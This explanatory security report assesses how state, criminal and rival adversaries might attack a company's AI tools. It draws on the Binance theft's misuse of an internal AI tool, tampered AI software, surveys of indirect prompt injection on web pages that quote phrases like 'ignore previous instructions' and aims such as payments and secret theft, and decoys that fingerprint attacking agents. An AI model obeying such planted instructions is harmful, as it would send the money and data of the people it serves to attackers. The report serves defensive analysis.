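Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, lost an estimated $6.34 billion on 29 October 2026 and published its first report on the theft on 3 November. The attack began in June, according to Constantin's *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (2026). An engineer on the team that looks after Binance's wallets downloaded a tampered developer tool that he had found through a search engine. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) identifies the tool as an altered installer for Homebrew, a program that developers use to install other software. The engineer had been looking for an AI coding product.

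Binance noticed the infection, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials. By then the attackers had learned what he did and who his colleagues were, so they knew whom to approach next.

Another engineer was looking for a new job. In September he received a message on a genuine recruitment site from someone posing as a project director. He went through several interviews, including a video call with the supposed chief executive of a company that didn't exist, and then downloaded a coding test to his work computer. The test contained malware that ran as he set the test up. According to Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026), the malware replaced a legitimate development component and connected the computer to a server the attackers controlled. Binance's security software did not detect it.

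On 20 October the attackers used this computer and an internal AI tool to reach the machines of two wallet engineers. On one machine they found a token, a digital pass that let its holder deploy containers (packaged programs) on the company's servers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to deploy a container with a malicious script, and the script gave them access to the service that signs Binance's transactions.

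In about four minutes, between 20:05 and 20:09 UTC, the attackers moved 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP out of five "hot" wallets, which stay connected to the internet. They then took other currencies, including about 18,270 bitcoin. Binance suspended withdrawals, but the attackers had already created authorisations that let them move assets outside the normal withdrawal system. Binance had to develop a special procedure to cancel these, and the last unauthorised transfer went through at 23:56.

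The attackers spent almost five months preparing and less than four hours stealing. Suspending withdrawals closed a route they were not using. Pellworth could make a similar mistake if it switched off its mail assistant while an intruder was using a stolen password to move through its network.

About $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total, had been frozen or blocked by the time of the report. Binance promised to cover its customers' losses and had replaced 98% of the affected assets by 31 October.

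The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed the Binance theft on TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group. The FBI also holds the group responsible for stealing $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025 and nearly $300 million from another company, KelpDAO, in April 2026 (Greig, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026). North Korea denies any part in the Binance theft. Kim Yo-jong, the sister of the country's leader, called the FBI's finding a "grave political provocation" (The Korea Herald, *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft*, 2026).

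No court has tested the attribution, and the attackers' software destroyed tools and traces as it ran. But the theft resembles other attempts that Binance blames on North Korea. The company says it stopped 57 of these in 2026, and *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) lists fake job interviews among the methods.

The clearest public evidence of automation comes from how the money moved afterwards. Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, counted about 40,000 transactions through some 12,000 wallets, with funds moving to a new wallet every 25 seconds. Its co-founder Tom Robinson thought people were probably supervising an automated system and did not think an AI agent was doing the work.

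### How the thieves used Binance's AI tool

Press accounts of Binance's report do not explain how the AI tool helped the attackers get from one engineer's computer to two others. Binance lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the techniques, and The Korea Herald describes the tool as a "springboard" to the deployment token. At least three explanations fit these descriptions.

The attackers may have used the tool as its owner would. If it accepted the infected computer's login and could search internal documents or run commands on other machines, they could have asked it for what they wanted without misleading the model. They may instead have tampered with the tool's software so that it delivered malware to other employees who used it, which would be an ordinary attack on AI software. They could also have planted text for the tool to read while it was working for the wallet engineers,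 which would be indirect prompt injection. No public evidence favours this last explanation over the other two.

Later statements suggest that the tool had too much access. EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year's AI Push* (2026) reports that co-chief executive Yi He said on 28 November that Binance had loosened some permissions during the year's push to adopt AI. InternetUA's *Binance пов'язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026), which relays a Yahoo Finance story, reports her saying that the theft may be linked to overly broad access for internal AI tools. It adds that nobody has yet established the final technical cause.

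Broad permissions fit best with the attackers simply having used the tool, but such permissions would also have made the other two methods more damaging. Binance's experience is therefore a good reason to keep permissions narrow, even though the method is unknown. It is not evidence that anyone has used prompt injection in a large theft, let alone used software to search for injections.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thinks the new element in the Binance theft was the victim's AI, not the attacker's. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he describes the other steps as classic: a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an over-broad deployment permission. "None of it required a model," he said. He calls the theft the first large incident to publicly raise the question of what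 hackers can do with a company's own AI tools.

Segal had no inside knowledge of the investigation, and he may be too confident that the attackers didn't use AI models. A fake company needs websites, messages and perhaps an altered face on a video call, all of which are easier to make with AI. But he is right that people could have done every step by hand, and North Korean groups had stolen large sums before AI tools were good. His company sells software that detects suspicious activity in video calls, which gives him a reason to stress the fake interviews but no reason to stress the AI tool.

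Segal's advice is mostly about the coding test. An engineer who runs a stranger's code on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can be deleted afterwards, loses nothing if the code is malicious. Segal also points out that an employee who becomes suspicious after a job interview has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting to looking for another job. He suggests that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports a suspicious interview. The promise costs nothing, and at Pellworth it might bring a warning weeks earlier than any software would.

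Binance has since rebuilt the wallet system and its AI tools. It is restricting employees to the information their jobs require, setting up isolated environments on company devices and bringing in three outside security companies for audits. It also tested staff with simulated deception, and seven failed, according to InternetUA. An attacker needs to deceive only one employee, so training alone would not have been enough.

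### Ordinary attacks on AI components

TeamPCP's compromise of LiteLLM in March 2026 shows how an attacker can profit from AI software without manipulating a model. LiteLLM is a gateway to several suppliers' models and needs an access key for each supplier, which made it a good place to plant a program that steals keys.

If Pellworth's coding agent had used LiteLLM and installed the tampered version in a routine update, that version would have run like any other software, collected the keys on the machine and sent them to the attackers. The model's resistance to prompt injection wouldn't have helped, because no model would have read anything unusual. Pellworth might have learned of the theft from its next bill, or from an extortion gang that had bought its passwords.

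The usual defence is to wait a few days before installing new versions, in case someone else finds a problem first. But waiting has become riskier because AI models can now turn a published security fix into a working attack quickly and cheaply. Pellworth could install urgent security fixes at once and hold back everything else. It could also give each key a spending limit and an early expiry date, and keep the gateway on a machine that holds no other passwords. These measures reduce the loss even if nobody recognises a bad update.

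Malicious add-ons for OpenClaw, a free AI agent that people run on their own computers, are a similar problem. An add-on gives the agent a new ability, such as managing a calendar or trading cryptocurrency, and can include code that runs with the user's permissions. Someone who installs a malicious one has installed malware, as the Binance engineer did in June. An attacker can automatically produce hundreds of plausible add-ons under different names. Pellworth's best defence is a list of add-ons that its own staff have inspected.

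An add-on can also contain written instructions for the agent, and malicious instructions would count as prompt injection. But an attacker who can already run code on the computer has little need for them, because code is more reliable. They would be more useful where the company scans add-ons for malicious code but doesn't read the instructions.

Tampering with a component also reaches many companies at once, which suits a gang that will take money from anyone but is awkward for a spy who wants one set of drawings. The tampered version will end up on thousands of computers, and whoever finds it first will warn everyone else, including Pellworth. The spy would do better with a package that only Pellworth was likely to install.

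### How the three adversaries would differ

Pellworth would probably notice a gang first, because a gang has to make itself known to collect a ransom and sends similar emails to many other companies. A spy wants to take the drawings without anyone knowing, and may wait months for a good moment. A rival would mostly use the public chatbot, where its questions mix with those of customers and the legal risk is lowest.

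The table describes each adversary's most likely attack on Pellworth. Real groups don't always fit one column. If the FBI is right about TraderTraitor, the Binance thieves prepared the way spies do but wanted money, as a gang would. A gang might also sell stolen drawings to a state or a rival.

| | State-linked group | Organised criminals | Commercial rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely target | Naval drawings, through the mail assistant; pump-control software, through the coding agent | Payment details, files worth a ransom, keys to rented models | The customer chatbot's instructions, discounts and order records |
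| Likely route | A stolen login, then an email from a supplier's hijacked mailbox or a package made for Pellworth | Stolen logins, tampered software, hidden instructions sent to many companies | Questions typed into the chatbot; recommendations planted in customers' assistants |
| Pace | Months of preparation, then minutes or hours of activity | Hours to weeks | One night of questions, or a few a day for months |
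| Visible traces | One odd email, and log entries that look like normal work | Similar emails at other companies, a sudden cloud bill, a ransom demand | Strange questions in the chat records, with little to show who asked them |
| Likely harm | Lost secrets, and possibly sabotage of the water utilities that use Pellworth's pumps | Stolen money, locked computers, published files | Lost bids and sales that Pellworth may never connect with an attack |

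## How much of this has been observed, and how good is the evidence?

Researchers have found thousands of prompt injections on public web pages. Most seem meant to annoy or repel AI systems, and very few try to steal anything. None of the published surveys links an injection to a state or to software that searches for attacks. But the surveys cover the open web, and an attack on a company like Pellworth would more likely arrive by email.

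### Surveys of the public web

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". The addresses made up about half of the October 2025 collection of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They also searched two databases of internet-connected machines. They found 31,206 matches, discarded the tutorials, news stories and other harmless uses, and confirmed 15,387 injections. About one page in 124,000 in the archive contained an injection. An injection counted as confirmed if someone had addressed an instruction to an AI system, whether or not any system had obeyed it.

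Security companies have published smaller collections. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, from March 2026, lists 22 techniques for building injected pages and describes 12 cases in addition to the scam page aimed at systems that review advertisements. The most common aims were irrelevant output (28.6%), destroying data (14.2%) and getting past content moderation (9.5%), but Unit 42 doesn't give the total number of cases. These shares are close to 6, 3 and 2 out of 21, though they would fit thousands of cases equally well. In April, Mayur Sewani of Forcepoint described ten more live pages in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*.

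The table sorts the cases by their main aim. Khodayari and colleagues' categories overlap, so their column adds up to more than 15,387.

| Aim | Khodayari and colleagues, injections | Unit 42, cases | Sewani, cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoil the AI's output, stop it working or destroy data | 8,894 | 4 | 4 |
| Protect personal or copyrighted content | 4,093 | 0 | 0 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 0 | 0 |
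| Promote a person, product or website | 1,521 | 3 | 2 |
| Obtain a payment | No such category | 4 | 2 |
| Steal data | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| Other or unclear | 2,632 | 0 | 1 |

Payment instructions account for six of the security companies' 22 cases, but they were too rare in the large survey to be given their own category. The companies probably chose their most alarming examples. Both lists include the same website, where a hidden comment tells an AI agent to send $5,000 by PayPal. Sewani considers the instruction ready for immediate use, but the website's owner could have written it as a joke.

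Attempted data theft was also rare in the large survey, at 13 injections, or about one in 1,200. Nine were aimed at the AI system's instructions and four at other secrets. Sewani's example contains a request for a secret key, but it also contains an instruction to the AI not to reveal "the flag", the name for the prize in hacking competitions, so the page may have been a puzzle.

Google reached a similar conclusion in *AI threats in the wild*, published in April 2026. Its researchers searched several monthly collections of Common Crawl for known phrases, used Gemini to judge the intent of each match, and checked the results by hand. They mostly found individual website owners playing pranks or running experiments. One owner told AI visitors to change their tone, and another sent them to a page that never finishes loading. The few attempts at data theft were crude.

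Google also reported that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but gave no counts, so the increase could have been from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300.

Most of these injections would probably fail. Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of them by asking 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them, with each page in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 8% for small models that received the page as plain text, and 0.6% for closed models across all formats. The models had no tools, so the test does not show how often an agent would go on to send a file or make a payment.

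Press coverage has sometimes reported attempts as successes. AI News (2026) wrote that web pages were "actively hijacking enterprise AI agents", although Google had described only what it found on the pages.

### Did anyone use automated discovery?

Sewani thinks similar wording on different sites suggests "organized tooling". Khodayari and colleagues found even more repetition, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of injections, but say their data does not show coordination. Copying is a simpler explanation, since anyone can take a famous phrase like "Ignore all previous instructions" from an article about prompt injection. One template appeared on 1,018 websites, nearly always once per site, which could just mean that their owners used the same ready-made settings.

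The scam page that Unit 42 found is the most systematic case. It contained 24 versions of its instruction, some labelled as numbered layers, so its author clearly hoped that at least one would work. But there is no sign that the author tested them on an advertisement checker and improved the ones that worked. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed success against such a checker. Google found promotional text that seemed to come from an automated marketing product, which is also different from software that tests its attacks.

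The surveys looked for known phrases, so they might not detect injections generated by search software. An attacker model such as the one in TAP writes ordinary sentences, and gradient search produces gibberish, neither of which has to contain a phrase on the researchers' list. Khodayari and colleagues therefore describe their count as a lower limit. The surveys would also have missed text in images, most text in other languages, and pages that show an injection only to AI agents.

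No comparable survey of email exists, because researchers cannot collect private email on that scale. Proofpoint, which examines email, has not seen criminals regularly use hidden instructions in it. Pellworth's mail assistant reads suppliers' messages far more often than strangers' websites, so the web surveys are only indirect evidence of its risk.

### Google's judgement and later reports

The best-known official judgement from a developer came in May 2026, when Google Threat Intelligence Group said that attackers had not achieved breakthroughs against the core security logic of frontier models. They were instead using familiar supply-chain methods, such as hiding malicious code in popular libraries or distributing tampered configuration files. Google cited TeamPCP's attack on LiteLLM as one example.

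Google's judgement is only about the models. Prompt injection can misdirect a badly configured assistant without overcoming the model's safety training, so Google could be right even if attackers were doing this regularly.

Later reports put more emphasis on prompt injection. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), published in September, describes attacks as moving from direct chat prompts to "complex indirect prompt injection" and the compromise of AI suppliers. Mandiant based the report partly on attacks that its testers carry out for clients, so the description may reflect what skilled testers can do as well as what criminals have done.

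Google's November findings show a bigger change, but in the use of AI against ordinary software. In September, Google had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack in the real world. Two months later it published *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), and Markovic (2026) reported in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* that one framework had exploited already-patched flaws without human input. An attacker that can do this has more of the skills needed to automate prompt injection, but the finding is not evidence that anyone has done so. It also doesn't test the May judgement, which was about the models' own defences.

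### Why a lack of reports is weak evidence

A successful attack becomes public only if the victim notices the loss and has a record of what the model read, an investigator recognises the planted text as the cause, and somebody publishes the finding.

Each of these can easily fail. Many companies record what their assistants do but not every document the assistants read. Even in a full record, a malicious instruction can look like ordinary business. "Please send the latest drawing to our workshop" could be an attack or a supplier's real request, and the only difference may be whether the sender was entitled to the drawing. A company that finds the cause may prefer not to tell its customers.

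Espionage is especially easy to miss because the victim still has the file. A thief who takes money leaves a gap in the accounts. Suppose that victims notice every theft of money but only 10% of thefts of documents. In both cases, suppose that 25% of the victims who notice have the necessary records, investigators find the cause in 40% of those cases, and half of the findings are published. The chance that any one theft becomes public is then

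money: 100% × 25% × 40% × 50% = 5%

documents: 10% × 25% × 40% × 50% = 0.5%

The absence of public cases can be good evidence against a criminal campaign but almost none against espionage, as a calculation with invented figures illustrates. If each theft of money by criminals using these attacks had a 5% chance of becoming public, the chance of seeing no public case after 100 thefts would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If each theft of documents by spies had a 0.5% chance of becoming public, the chance of seeing none after ten thefts would be 0.995¹⁰, or about 95%. Someone who initially gave each campaign a 50% probability would, after seeing no public cases, lower it to less than 1% for the criminal campaign and about 49% for the espionage.

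Profitable crime also becomes visible when gangs demand ransoms, banks investigate disputed payments, or sellers boast about tools that make money. If prompt injection had become a large criminal business, many victims would probably have complained by now. This argument is much weaker for a few large thefts, or for payments as small as the $3 requested in one of Zscaler's cases, which an accounts department might never question.

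The method of an attack can remain unclear even when the loss is known. Binance knows to within a few million dollars how much it lost, but the public still doesn't know what the thieves did with its AI tool. A company could report a prompt injection as a stolen password because its investigators know how to look for stolen passwords.

### Telling a program from a person

Most of the traces that search software leaves are its failed attempts. If an attacker rehearses on a copy of Pellworth's mail assistant, the thousands of failed attempts stay on the copy, and Pellworth receives one email. A person might have written the same email on the first try, so the wording alone can't show whether software found it.

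A public chatbot provides better evidence because the attempts happen there. Pellworth could look for hundreds of messages sent at regular intervals, each building on the earlier one that came closest to succeeding. Speed would show only that a program sent the messages, since a person could have written them all in advance. A careful attacker could also hide the automation by having the software send only a few messages a day.

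Style is another clue that an attacker used an AI model. Google Threat Intelligence Group used it to conclude that criminals had developed an exploit with one. But office workers also use models to write emails, so a machine-like style in a message to Pellworth would prove very little.

### Fingerprinting the attacker's software

*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, November 2026) offers a way to identify the AI behind some attacks. The researchers built decoy servers that an attacking agent must answer correctly to get what it wants. They tried to identify both the agent's model and its *harness*, the software that gives the model tools and runs its commands.

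One decoy offers passwords and keys for some electrical substations. To connect, an agent must state which model it is running on, then write several short documents, such as a risk assessment, before the server releases anything. The researchers' software takes the first plausible model name the agent gives, skipping any on a list of names that agents often give falsely. The list is necessary because 13 of the 15 models tested sometimes gave the name of the same retired Claude model.

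If an agent gives no usable name, the software compares the agent's writing with samples from known models. It counts short sequences of letters, gives more weight to unusual ones, and picks the model whose samples are most similar.

Another decoy identifies the harness from its behaviour. It leaves a request unanswered for 150 seconds to measure how long the harness waits before timing out. It also leaks passwords in several formats, because some harnesses hide part of a password before passing it to the model, and the agent then tries to log in with the shortened version.

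The combined method identified the right model in 90% to 92% of attacks on two of the decoys. Using writing style alone, the researchers identified it in only 36% to 54%, so most of the accuracy came from agents giving their own names. In a separate test with four harnesses, the researchers identified the right harness 92% of the time.

These results depend on agents not disguising their identity. When the researchers told six models to give a false name, the accuracy of the combined method fell from 95% to 8%. It recovered to 79% when the software accepted a name only if it had writing samples from that model. The test favoured the software, which had samples from all six models and none from the models they were pretending to be.

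The method also needs the attacker's agent to visit a decoy and work through its questions. Someone who emails Pellworth a hidden instruction never does this, so Pellworth would have only one short text, which a person might have edited. The researchers did not test anything like that. The method would be more useful against an intruder's agent exploring Pellworth's servers.

Even a correct fingerprint identifies only the attacker's software. Both thieves and a state-backed group have used ARTEX, often with the same cheap DeepSeek models. If a decoy detected that combination, Pellworth would still not know whether the attacker wanted a ransom or information about a submarine pump. Investigators usually name a group by linking servers, accounts, payments and choice of victims across several attacks. The text of an injection adds little to that evidence because anyone who finds it can copy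 it.

### How far to trust the sources

Security companies see attacks that nobody else does, but they also sell protection against them. Unit 42 describes prompt injection as "actively weaponized" and lists its parent company's products in the same article. Sewani writes that in every case an AI agent read the page and "a real-world action executes", but the only evidence is the text on the pages. Their examples are useful because other people can check the websites, but their statements about the scale of the threat deserve less trust. Unit 42's admission that it knows of no successful attack on an advertisement checker is more convincing because it doesn't help sell products.

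AI developers can monitor abuse of their own services but see little of what happens elsewhere. Google can study what hackers type into Gemini, but not what they do with a downloaded model on their own computers. As attackers move to open-weight models, developers may see less abuse even if the total has not fallen. Developers also have mixed motives, because they want customers to believe both that their models are safe and that attackers' use of AI calls for better defences.

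Forum sellers exaggerate, so their advertisements are better evidence of what criminals want than of what they can do. Government agencies have less reason to exaggerate and may have secret intelligence, but outsiders usually cannot check their judgements.

Khodayari and colleagues give the most detail about their method, and nothing in their paper promotes a product. But their main data is more than a year old, and more companies have begun using agents since then, which gives attackers more reason to write injections.

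Several reports can also rest on the same evidence. Google and Khodayari and colleagues both searched Common Crawl, so their agreement is weaker support than two surveys of different data would be. News stories often add even less. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes the web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps, but it relies on the Google and Forcepoint studies and adds no cases of its own. The description also overstates how common the traps are, since one page in 124,000 is a very small share of the web.

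### What would be strong evidence

To prove that software found an attack, investigators would need records of the search, including failed attempts and their scores, or chatbot logs that clearly show a program learning from its failures. They would also have to tie this evidence to a particular adversary. Proof that someone manipulated the model would not be enough to show that software found the attack.

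| Adversary | Strong evidence | Weaker evidence that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| State-linked group | Search software and copies of commercial assistants on computers already tied to the group, with a matching attack in a victim's logs | A government warning without technical details, or a strange email to a ministry |
| Organised criminals | Payments from several companies' agents to one account, with logs showing that planted text caused them; a purchased tool that researchers see testing and improving attacks on current assistants | A forum advertisement, or a wallet containing money from unknown sources |
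| Commercial rival | Invoices or messages showing that managers paid for the search, with chatbot logs that match its attempts | Thousands of strange questions in one night, or a rival's chatbot that gives similar answers |

A supplier of mail assistants might be the first to find such evidence. If it spotted a customer rehearsing attacks, it could compare them with attacks on its other customers. It would still need to identify who was behind the account, and a security researcher's account might look much the same.

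Better records could also make a lack of cases more informative. Suppose 300 randomly chosen companies kept complete records of what their agents read and did for a year, and a reliable search found no successful injection. The true share of companies affected would then probably be below 1%, because at 1% or more the search would have had at least a 95% chance of finding a victim. If the search could recognise only half the attacks, the limit would be 2%. Even then, we would learn little about spies, who might attack only a few ministries and shipbuilders outside the sample.
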